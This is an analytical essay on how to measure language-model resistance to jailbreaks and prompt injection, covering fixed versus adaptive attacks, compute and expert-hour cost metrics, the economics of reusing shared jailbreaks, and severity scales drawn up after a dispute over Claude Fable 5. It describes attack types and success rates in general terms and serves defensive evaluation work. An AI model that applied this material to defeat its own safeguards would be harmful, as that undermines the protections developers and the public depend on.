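Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Nasr and colleagues found no common test among the 12 defences they studied, so they used different benchmarks for different defences. Xu and colleagues also describe jailbreak evaluation as fragmented. They compared 13 attacks and 5 defences on several measures, including whether an attack works consistently from run to run and whether it carries over to other models. The results often contradicted conclusions based on attack success rates alone.

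The closest thing to an industry standard is a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe a draft version in *AILuminate Security*. Testers first send a model hazardous requests in plain form and measure the share of replies that don't violate the benchmark's rules. They then apply publicly known jailbreaks to the requests and measure the share again, with the same grader. The difference is the resilience gap:

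$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}.$$

MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them scored lower under attack than in normal use. That is unsurprising, since the jailbreaks were already known to work on some models, and it doesn't show how the models differ. The size of each model's drop is more informative, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose model A gives safe replies to 99% of plain requests and 90% of disguised ones, while model B gives safe replies to 70% and 68%. Model B drops by 2 points and model A by 9, but model B is far less safe under attack. The benchmark therefore also grades each model's performance with and without jailbreaks.

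The draft covers only openly available models and doesn't name them, so customers can't use it to choose between commercial products. It also counts hateful text and bad specialist advice alongside help with weapons. Goel and colleagues present it mainly as a trial of the method and planned a full version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026.

AutoAttack is a fixed procedure that calculates new changes for every classifier and image, whereas a list of known jailbreaks gives every model the same prewritten prompts. A developer can block those prompts by training on them. Blocking a procedure that produces new prompts for each model is harder, although developers can tune their defences to that as well.

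### What happens when the attacker adapts

The main objection to testing with a fixed list of attacks is that it rewards developers for stopping those attacks, while a real attacker will try others. To measure how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, using the adaptive attack they thought most likely to work against each. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user.

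Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, which trains a model on examples of prompt injection, let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Against two others, which rely on making the user's real request more prominent, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. The most resistant of four detectors that screen text failed 71% of the time.

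The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. On a selected subset of cases, the fixed attacks never succeeded, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Even the automated search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find, although the human figure combines the efforts of hundreds of people, and one person alone might not have done as well.

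These results probably overstate the gap for the best commercial systems. Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked individual defences from research papers, and set no tight limit on computation. When they attacked detectors, their search also had access to the detector's confidence, which a commercial service would normally hide. They warn that the rates aren't comparable across defences. But they checked every successful attack by hand, so the high rates aren't due to a faulty grader.

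Evidence from commercial systems is less clear-cut but supports the same conclusion. UK AISI's testers jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, but FAR.AI's static attacks later failed on it. An adaptive attack has also defeated deployed classifiers that random search failed to defeat.

A low success rate for fixed attacks may even be a bad sign. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A model trained to recognise the attacks on a public list will score well on that list even if it can't recognise any others.

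### Is a floor still worth having?

Supporters of fixed attacks can reply that these tests still set a minimum standard. If a public jailbreak works on a model, anyone can use it, so the model isn't safe, whether or not better attacks exist. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard relies on the same reasoning. Fixed attacks also imitate one real threat fairly well, the novice who copies a prompt from a forum and gives up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though they broke every detector they tested. And because every model faces the same attacks, results from testers of different skill can be compared.

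This reply is convincing when a model fails. When a model passes, the value of the result depends on how much weaker the reference attack is than the best known attack. For the leading image classifier in 2021, the difference was 0.02 points, so the AutoAttack score was a good estimate of how the classifier would do against any known attack. The language model defence let through 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones, a difference of 94 points, so its score on fixed attacks was nearly worthless as an estimate of its real strength.

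Publishers of jailbreak benchmarks could copy RobustBench and show two figures for each model, one for the reference attack and one for the best attack demonstrated so far. Readers could then compare models on the first figure and use the second to judge how much to trust it. The second figure would depend on how hard people had tried to break the model, so an unpopular model might look safer than it is.

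### What to require of a reference attack

Two teams that run a reference attack on the same model should get the same result, apart from chance. RobustBench's organisers can check this by running AutoAttack themselves on the classifiers that designers share. Commercial developers keep their models private and may change the safeguards at any time, so teams who test a month apart may be attacking different systems. Testers should at least record the date and the model version. If the attack uses a second language model to write prompts, as the automated search by Nasr and colleagues does, they also need to use the same version of that model each time.

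Making an attack easy to reproduce also makes it easier to misuse. A trusted body could reduce this risk by keeping the full procedure private and running it on everyone's models, but then outsiders couldn't verify the results.

The attack also needs a fixed budget. AutoAttack allows 100 steps for each run of a gradient attack and 5,000 queries per image for the random search. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limits, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. That is a reasonable way to refute a claim of robustness, but it gives nearly the same result for every defence. With a fixed budget, testers can distinguish a model that fails after 100 queries from one that fails after 50,000. The budget should be large enough that a defence doesn't survive only because the testers stopped early.

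The attack should beat random search given the same budget, and testers should compare the two on each request as well as on average. If each succeeds on half the requests, they may have succeeded on the same half or, between them, on every request. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an input as a failure of the defence if any attack succeeds on it. A warning like AutoAttack's would also help, by marking any model on which random search found something the main attack missed. On models where neither finds anything, testers can use cases with known solutions.

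Finally, testers need to revise the attack. Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack without adjustable settings did consistently better on many models with a similar amount of computation. Researchers have proposed successors, including an automatically assembled set of attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), but Bunzel's 2026 comparison still uses AutoAttack scores. A jailbreak benchmark would probably go out of date much sooner, because developers patch the weaknesses that testers report.

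Updating the reference attack on a schedule announced in advance, such as once a year, would stop testers from changing it just when a particular model did badly. But each new version would make scores harder to compare with earlier ones, because a lower score might reflect a stronger attack instead of a weaker model. To link the old and new scores, testers could run both versions on every model still available at the changeover.

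## Measuring attacks in money, computation and expert time

Anyone who sets a budget for a reference attack has to choose a unit. AutoAttack's budget is in steps and queries, FAR.AI reports dollars, and the UK AI Security Institute reports the hours its experts spend. An attack can need a large budget in one of these units and almost none in another.

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
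| Queries | How often the attacker contacts the model, and so how many chances the developer has to notice | Work between queries, such as computation on the attacker's own machines |
| Computation | The machine work behind an attack, whatever hardware does it | Human skill and the risk of losing accounts |
| Money | Everything an attacker can buy, in a unit that people can compare with a budget or a payoff | Skills and access that aren't for sale |
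| Expert hours | Skill and ingenuity, which the strongest attacks depend on | The expert's tools, and differences between experts |
| Elapsed time | How long defenders have to react | How many people and machines worked at once |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for jailbreaks, which would cost more than $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 per GPU hour. But 10,000 GPUs running in parallel would finish the search in about three days, with little human work once it was running.

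### Counting computation instead of queries

Most papers on jailbreaks count queries. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that this treats every query as equally expensive. They borrow the idea of a work factor from older security research, meaning the computation an attacker needs to get in, and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. For a model with $N$ parameters (its learned numbers), processing $L$ tokens takes about

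$$C \approx 2NL$$

The researchers measure computational pressure as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used over all the attempts on a request, averaged across requests. They count the work of the target model, the grader and any other model that helps to write prompts. Calculating a gradient adds roughly twice as many FLOPs as running the model.

To draw a risk-compute curve, they give the attacker a budget of $\lambda$ queries per request. They then plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, $\hat R(\lambda)$, against the average computation used so far, $\bar C(\lambda)$, and repeat this for budgets of up to ten queries. Their main summary figure is the computation at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests:

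$$C_{@0.5} = \min_\lambda \{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}.$$

The tests covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests and three published attacks. The template attack puts the request into one of several standard framings. The rewriting attack uses a second language model to rephrase the request after each refusal. The gradient attack needs the model's weights to tune a string of tokens. The table gives the success rate within ten queries, followed by the computation, in trillions of FLOPs, needed to succeed on half the requests. "Never" means not within ten queries.

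| Model | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99%, 8.2 | 99%, 15.5 | 99%, 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 94%, 22.8 | 97%, 38.9 | 73%, 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 100%, 9.2 | 100%, 11.2 | 100%, 59.3 |
| Tulu 3, after training on examples | 50%, 52.4 | 42%, never | 31%, never |
| Tulu 3, final version | 90%, 25.7 | 79%, 72.4 | 54%, 503.6 |
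| Qwen3, 4 billion | 86%, 21.2 | 98%, 31.3 | 36%, never |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 83%, 24.5 | 75%, 44.8 | 67%, 189.0 |

All three attacks succeeded on every request against the first version of Tulu 3, so success rates alone would show no difference between them. But the gradient attack used 6.4 times as much computation as the template attack to reach a 50% success rate. It tests 128 candidate prompts on the attacker's own copy of the model at each step, and all that work counts as a single query.

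Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models deter attacks that need a lot of computation but not those that need little. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the computation used rose 20-fold for the gradient attack and only 2.8-fold for the template attack. Much of this contrast comes from how they count computation. Their formula assigns 14 times as much computation to each token on the larger model, which accounts for most of the 20-fold rise even if that model resists no better. The template attack's total includes grading by the same 8-billion-parameter model in both cases, so the target's size affects the total less. The success rates are better evidence for the conclusion, because the gradient attack's rate fell from 99% to 73% and the template attack's only from 99% to 94%.

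The absolute figures are doubtful too. At the text lengths the paper gives, grading one reply would take about 30 trillion FLOPs, more than the 8.2 trillion reported for the whole template attack on the smallest model.

A rational attacker will use whichever attack takes the fewest resources, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. Extra safety training raised that figure for the Qwen3 model by only about 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5. It also made the gradient attack easier, perhaps because the training used harmful requests in ordinary language, while the gradient attack produces strange strings of tokens. Tulu 3 was most robust partway through its training, and the later stages made it easier to attack while improving it in other ways.

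A single figure for a model also hides differences between kinds of harm. For the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the template attack needed about five times as much computation to succeed on half the harassment requests as on half the cybercrime requests. The extra training had made cybercrime requests more efficient to attack, so the average would mislead a customer worried about cybercrime.

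An attacker can also do the heavy computation on one model and use the result on another. The researchers tuned prompts on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and sent them to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where 15% of the requests succeeded. The success rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so more computation of this kind would probably not have helped much.

The rankings of the models hardly changed on a second set of 100 requests. But none of the attacks adapted to a particular defence, and none of the models had a commercial developer's classifiers protecting it. The attacks also cost so little that a tenfold difference in computation won't deter anyone. A full run of the gradient attack on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is at most 10 cents per request, compared with a cent or less for the template attack.

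### From ten minutes to seven hours

Defeating commercial safeguards costs more than pennies, and much of the cost is skilled labour. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. UK AISI's testers needed 10 minutes of expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and over 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. They used a publicly known weakness against the earlier model but had to develop a new attack for the later one. UK AISI doesn't name the models, so they may differ in developer as well as generation.

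The institute's universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information that was nearly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. The institute has jailbroken every system it tested, so all of them would count as broken, but they can still be compared by the hours of expert work each jailbreak took.

The expert time needed also varies a lot within a single generation. According to Davies, breaking one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to developers' investment in safeguards. The institute's competition data support this, because a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

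The clearest figure for 2026 is the six hours of expert work the institute needed to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak produced forbidden material for every malicious cyber request it supplied, including in longer tasks with several exchanges. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that customers may never have faced. Some of the institute's later jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol also took only hours.

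The seven-hour figure from 2025 is for biology, long the best-defended domain, and the six-hour figure from 2026 is for cyber, so the two don't show a lack of progress. If cyber had been among the domains that took 10 minutes in 2025, six hours would be a large improvement.

### Do hours measure the safeguard or the testers?

The time a search takes depends on both the safeguard and the people attacking it. A simple way to write this is

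$$T = \frac{W}{s},$$

where $W$ is the amount of work the safeguard demands and $s$ is how fast the testers get through it. If a safeguard becomes twice as hard to defeat while the testers become twice as fast, $T$ stays the same. Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric" and says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. His team's hours therefore probably understate how much safeguards have improved.

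Tools make $s$ especially hard to measure. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's testers using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to an AI system until its safeguards failed. Timing the testers during the attack would leave out most of that work, as well as the time they had already spent building the algorithm. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, from UK AISI, automates the search for a jailbreak. With a tool like this, breaking the next model's safeguards might take fewer expert hours and much more computation, even if those safeguards were stronger. A novice without such tools would need far longer than the institute's experts, though UK AISI doesn't estimate how long.

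The time a search takes also depends on luck. If testers have the same chance of finding a jailbreak in each hour of searching, a single seven-hour search is consistent, at 90% confidence, with an average anywhere from about 2 to 136 hours. Under the same assumption, if two models were equally hard to jailbreak, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. The gap between 10 minutes and 7 hours therefore probably reflects a real difference in difficulty, but a gap between 5 and 10 hours could easily be luck.

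Testers could separate these effects by keeping an old model with its safeguards frozen and having new people attack it each year, since anyone who had broken it before would remember how. If the new people took half as long as the earlier ones, the institute could double its latest figures for new models to put them on the old scale. Having several people attack each model separately would also show how much results vary between experts. Both checks take scarce expert time, but without them a published figure such as "seven hours" mostly reflects what one skilled team could do with the tools it had then.

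### Finding a jailbreak once and using it many times

The institute's hours measure the discovery cost, which is what it takes to find a working jailbreak for the first time. Using it again costs far less. If $D$ is the discovery cost and $m$ is the cost of each further use, an attacker who gets $n$ harmful answers pays, per answer,

$$\frac{D}{n} + m.$$

Suppose $D$ is $14,000, close to the lower bound that FAR.AI reports for the strongest models, and $m$ is $1. An $m$ of $1 could arise if each answer takes 20 cents of queries and the developer closes a $20 account after every 25 answers. A single answer then costs $14,001, while a thousand answers cost $15 each.

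The discovery cost makes up most of the price until the attacker has obtained 14,000 answers ($D/m$). Beyond that point, a developer can raise the price more by making each use more expensive than by making the jailbreak harder to find. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI could do this by responding to a suspicious account with extra monitoring, tighter restrictions, suspension or a ban. For GPT-6 Astra, it is more conservative with accounts it considers higher-risk. If OpenAI closed the $20 account after two answers instead of 25, $m$ would rise from $1 to $10.20.

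Sharing a jailbreak spreads the $14,000 cost of discovering it over more answers. If 100 attackers share it and get 1,000 answers each, discovery adds $0.14 to the $1 cost of each answer, for an average of $1.14. Someone who downloads the jailbreak for free pays only the $1 per answer. In cryptography, by contrast, preparation can cost so much that the cost per victim stays high even with a trillion victims.

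Patching has the opposite effect because it limits $n$. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after 50 answers, each one has cost $281. OpenAI says it reproduces, fixes and retests reported jailbreaks. It also tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so an old one shouldn't start working again when a new model comes out.

Attackers may not have to start again after a patch. Suppose they can get round each patch by altering the old jailbreak for $1,000. To obtain 1,000 answers, 50 at a time, they need the original discovery and 19 alterations, which cost $33,000 in total.

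| Situation | Answers obtained | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker wants a single answer | 1 | $14,001 |
| One attacker, no patch | 1,000 | $15 |
| 100 attackers share the jailbreak, no patch | 100,000 | $1.14 |
| The developer patches after 50 answers | 50 | $281 |
| The developer patches every 50 answers, and each alteration costs $1,000 | 1,000 | $34 |

The same jailbreak can cost between about $1 and $14,000 per answer, depending on what happens after somebody finds it. A tester who publishes only $D$ leaves out most of what determines the price. It would help to also publish an estimate of $m$, the developer's usual time to patch, and the cost of finding a variation that still works. The last figure is probably the least known, and it matters a great deal because patching barely slows attackers down if a new variation costs almost nothing to find.

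Sharing and patching also affect each other. Posting a jailbreak on a public forum gives it to more attackers, but also lets the developer see it and patch it. Attackers who keep it secret may have longer to use it, but they have to supply more of the resources needed to find it. A developer can't patch a model whose weights it has already published, so attackers can keep using a jailbreak indefinitely on their own machines, with no accounts to lose. Davies found such models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

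### How other industries rate resistance

Before people can call a safeguard broken, they still have to decide how much money, computation and expert time an attack should take. Two older kinds of security testing offer possible ways to decide this.

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Evaluators give each successful attack points for five things: the time it took, the attacker's expertise, their knowledge of the product, their access to it, and their equipment. In version 3.1 of the method, an attack that takes up to a day scores 0 for time, and one that takes more than six months scores 19. A layman scores 0 for expertise and an expert 6. The product's rating depends on the successful attack with the lowest total. A product earns no rating if that total is below 10, and the highest rating requires at least 25.

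Both attacks in UK AISI's 2025 results would score 0 for time because each took less than a day, so the time scores would not reflect the 40-fold difference in hours. The second attack would still score higher overall, because it took an expert (6 points) and perhaps specialised equipment (4 points), while a layman might have copied the first from a public source. That would bring the second model to about 10 points, just enough for the lowest rating. These scores are rough, since nobody has written official rules for applying the table to jailbreaks.

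The table's main advantage is that it records expertise and equipment separately, so a team can't make a safeguard look weak just by bringing better tools. Adding the points together is harder to justify, because the weights are a judgment. Expertise adds 6 points and six months adds 19, and different weights could reverse the ranking of two models. Evaluators of smart cards also score the work of identifying an attack separately from the work of exploiting it. Jailbreak testers could copy this directly, because it is the distinction between $D$ and $m$.

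Makers of safes use a simpler rating system, run by Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company. A TL-15 safe withstands 15 minutes of attack with a stated set of tools, including common hand tools and portable power tools. A TRTL-60 safe withstands 60 minutes of attack with tools and cutting torches. The testers may study the safe's design beforehand, and the clock runs only while they are working on the safe.

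A buyer can compare these minutes with the time guards take to respond to an alarm. A shop whose guards arrive in ten minutes may need only a 15-minute safe. An AI developer could likewise require a safeguard to withstand attack for longer than the developer's monitoring takes to find and close an attacker's accounts. This threshold would be based on a measurable response time rather than an arbitrary round number of dollars or hours.

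However, a burglar who has opened one safe has to spend nearly as long on the next, even if it is the same model. The safe's rating therefore measures the effort each use takes, $m$, whereas the institute's hours measure $D$. Once someone has shared a jailbreak, the next attacker may need only seconds. A seven-hour rating would therefore indicate much less protection for a language model than for a safe, unless the developer could patch the jailbreak before it spread.

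### Should an attack cost more than it is worth?

Security economists often suggest that a defence is good enough when an attack costs more than the attacker can gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues similarly argue that real attackers have limited budgets and look for a return on their investment. Imperfect safeguards would then be adequate if breaking them were expensive enough to make misuse a bad investment.

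Suppose a criminal needs 20 answers to produce ransomware and expects to earn $5,000 from it. With the figures used above, finding and using a jailbreak would cost $14,020, so a criminal who only wants money won't do it. But if 100 criminals with the same plan split the discovery cost, each pays $160 in total and makes a profit of $4,840. To make the jailbreak a bad investment for the whole group, the discovery cost would have to exceed $498,000, which is 100 times the $4,980 each criminal would have left after paying $20 for the answers.

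The threshold should therefore depend on what a jailbreak is worth to everyone who can use it before the developer patches it, so faster patching lowers the threshold. If only two of the criminals can profit before the patch, they gain $9,960 together, and a discovery cost of $14,000 is enough to deter them. If three can, they gain $14,940, which leaves a profit of $940 after the discovery cost.

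Even this version assumes that whoever finds the jailbreak wants to profit from it. Some people look for jailbreaks out of curiosity or for prestige and publish the results. Criminals can then use these jailbreaks without paying the discovery cost, so they compare their expected earnings only with $m$. A high discovery cost deters them only if nobody else is willing to pay it. The rule may still be useful for fraud or ransomware, where attackers mostly want money and developers can estimate their earnings, but developers should account for jailbreaks that others publish for free.

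The rule has a more serious problem with chemical and biological weapons. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people isn't seeking a profit, so what the attack is worth to them can't be stated in dollars. Under the rule, either every safeguard looks good enough or none does, depending on whether the developer sets that value at zero or treats it as unlimited.

Defenders of cost thresholds can reply that such attackers still have limited money, time and skill. The developer can estimate what plausible attackers can spend instead of what they hope to gain. The hypothetical safety case by Clymer and colleagues does this by covering novices with less than $30,000. The richest of these novices could afford a $14,000 jailbreak, but they would have less left for materials and equipment. For someone who works alone and can't hire an expert, the hours of work may be a greater obstacle than the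 money.

This reply supports setting a threshold for the resources an attack must require, but it doesn't establish how high a safe threshold would be. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists, its own laboratories and far more money than a lone novice. A threshold that stops nearly all would-be attackers may still let through a group like this, which is also more likely to carry out the rest of its plan. When one success could kill thousands, a developer has to estimate how much harm the remaining attackers could do, as well as what share of attackers the threshold stops.

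UK AISI suggests that safeguards should have the more modest aim of gaining time. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so models with dangerous abilities will eventually be available without strong safeguards. Good protection on the leading models can delay this and give defenders a period to prepare, which some researchers call an "adaptation buffer". On this view, an attack should require enough money, computation and expert time to keep most attackers out until the preparations are finished. That amount could be easier to estimate than the value of a massacre to the person planning it, but only if somebody has specified the preparations and is carrying them out.

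## Comparing a jailbreak with what attackers could already do

Safeguards can delay the spread of a dangerous ability only while attackers can't get that ability elsewhere. Once they can, even a jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards gives them little. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have therefore proposed judging jailbreaks against a counterfactual baseline, what the attacker could have done without the jailbreak. By this standard, a safeguard has failed to the extent that getting past it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

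*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the idea with a ladder whose rungs are the steps an attacker is able to take toward causing harm. Every attacker starts with some rungs in place, an AI model can add others, and the rungs still missing separate the attacker from the harm. Even a perfect explanation from the model adds no rung if the attacker could already take that step.

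The gain from a jailbreak can be written as a subtraction. Let $P_J$ be the attacker's chance of completing a harmful task with the jailbroken model, and $P_0$ the chance with the best alternative. The gain is

$$G = \max(0,\; P_J - P_0).$$

A different calculation ignores the alternatives and compares the jailbroken model with the same model in two other conditions. Let $P_G$ be the chance of success when the safeguards work and $P_U$ the chance when there are none. The share of the blocked ability that the jailbreak recovers is

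$$R = \frac{P_J - P_G}{P_U - P_G}.$$

Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of producing working ransomware with the guarded model, 50% with the jailbroken one and 60% with an unguarded one. The jailbreak recovers 82% of the blocked ability ($R$). If public tools would give the criminal a 20% chance, the gain from the jailbreak ($G$) is 30 percentage points. If better public tools raise that chance to 50% a year later, the gain falls to zero, but the recovered share is still 82% because the model and its safeguards haven't changed. Two people may then disagree about whether to worry, because the one who calls the safeguards broken is thinking of $R$ and the other is thinking of $G$.

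### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon reported a way around its cyber safeguards. On 12 June, the US government issued a directive under its export controls, which restrict what technology may go to foreign users. Anthropic suspended the model, and the government lifted the directive on 30 June. Gleave describes the cause as an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

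Anthropic replied that weaker models had found the same software vulnerabilities. This reply uses the counterfactual definition. If anyone could have found the vulnerabilities with a weaker model, the gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 was close to zero. But the reply doesn't show that the safeguards worked. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, so it evidently thought the safeguards needed fixing.

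The government's action fits a stricter definition, under which safeguards have failed once somebody gets the model to do something the safeguards were meant to prevent. If officials held that view, what weaker models could find was irrelevant. Alternatively, they might have accepted Anthropic's definition but expected the technique to get more out of the model than Amazon had shown. In that case, testing the technique on harder targets could have settled the disagreement.

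Anthropic had an interest in its conclusion because it couldn't sell access to Fable 5 during the suspension. It also used the definition that made the jailbreak look least serious. Its reply may still be correct, but it would be more convincing if someone without a stake in the outcome had run the comparison.

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers are meant to block.

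| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known, legitimate users |
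| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malicious software | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic's list puts finding vulnerabilities in two categories, depending on what other models and tools can do. This makes the counterfactual baseline part of Anthropic's definition of what the safeguard should block. If Anthropic's reply was right, the jailbreak got Fable 5 to do low-risk work that the company would prefer to allow. But Anthropic published the list after the dispute, so it is poor evidence of what the company claimed when it released the model.

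Anthropic allows some of this work because defenders need to know about a flaw before they can fix it. It notes that the US government also considers responsible disclosure of new vulnerabilities to be in the national interest in most cases. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch, so Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation. It therefore matters whether a jailbreak produces only a description of a flaw or also a working exploit.

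### When a weaker model finds the same flaw

A weaker model's ability to find a flaw doesn't show that it is as useful to attackers as a stronger model, because finding a flaw is much easier when someone has pointed to the right code. Suppose a program has 10,000 files, one of which contains a serious flaw. A weaker model recognises that flaw 80% of the time, but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other files. A tester who gives it only the flawed file will probably conclude that it matches the stronger model.

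An attacker who doesn't know where to look would have to run the weaker model on the whole program and would get about 500 false alarms. If a stronger model raises false alarms on only 0.1% of files with no flaws, the attacker would get about 10. If an expert needs an hour to check each report, the attacker would need about 500 hours of checking with the weaker model and about 10 with the stronger one. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft severity scale, which rates a jailbreak's capability gain lower if an expert has to pick out the useful outputs from many useless ones.

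A fair comparison would therefore give both models the same code, instructions and budget, without telling either where the flaw is. Testers would report how often each model finds the flaw, how many false alarms it raises and how much the search costs. They should also choose the weaker models in advance. If they try twenty and report only the one that succeeded, the result is weak evidence of what an attacker who picked one model would have achieved.

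The comparison should also cover what the jailbreak technique can do, not only what the person who reported it demonstrated. A responsible tester may choose an easy or well-known flaw to avoid creating a new danger. If weaker models can find that flaw too, the demonstration shows no gain, but the technique might still get the model to do harder tasks. Anthropic says it worries about a jailbreak that lets Fable 5 reliably find types of vulnerability that no other model can, and one easy example can't rule this out.

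### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreaks when it brought Fable 5 back, and published a draft in July 2026. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the company that reported the jailbreak is also helping to write it.

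The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from 0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

1. **Capability gain** is how far one successful use of the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
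2. **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
3. **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
4. **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

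Capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. For example, a jailbreak could produce work that impresses an experienced hacker but require very delicate prompting, so it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. They may then raise the level but not lower it, which prevents a developer from using its discretion to play down a finding. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

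A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain gets level 0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. The person who chooses the baseline therefore has far more influence on the result than anyone who scores the other axes. If a developer scores jailbreaks of its own model, the rule against lowering the final level offers little protection, because the developer can reach level 0 by arguing that other tools already give attackers the same capability.

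The zero rule explains Anthropic's Log4Shell example. Finding that flaw would have been a capability gain in December 2021 but isn't one today, because public tools can now find it.

Anthropic wants its classifiers to block every request for ransomware, whatever other tools can do. If a jailbreak gets Fable 5 to write ransomware no better than what criminals can already buy, the classifier has failed, yet the jailbreak scores level 0 under the rule. That is consistent if the scale measures danger to the public, but level 0 is not evidence that the classifier works.

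Capability gain may also give too much weight to experts. The draft emphasises whether a jailbreak helps experts and not only novices. According to SecurityBrief UK, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task needs. These criteria can conflict. Suppose a jailbreak raises the chance of success from 1% to 11% for 1,000 novices and from 60% to 90% for 20 experts, adding about 100 successful attacks by novices and 6 by experts. Each expert attack may do more damage, but a scale that mostly counted help to experts would miss most of the additional attacks.

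### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. As Tom's Hardware describes it, the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, although the outlet had no confirmation that the company helped write the framework.

The Forum scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four factors. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The assessor combines severity and likelihood into a final rating from low to critical.

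| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version, according to Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| No capability gain | Other available tools do as well, and scoring stops | Existing models or tools do as well, and ordinary policies and security ratings apply |
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output or a large acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences | Ability similar to that of a model without safeguards |
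| Breadth | 0 if the technique works on a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | 0 if a skilled person has to steer the model, 3 if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | 0 for months of specialist work or a confidential technique, full marks for a public one | 0 for great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |

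One change is in how capability gain limits the result. In Anthropic's draft, scoring stops if the gain is zero, and otherwise the gain is one of four numbers added together. A jailbreak with a slight gain that is public, broad and easy to use could therefore outscore one with a severe gain, unless the assessor raised the level of the severe one. In the Forum's version, capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. A jailbreak that adds little can't get a high rating merely because it is easy to find, and a serious one can't get the lowest rating merely because few people know about it.

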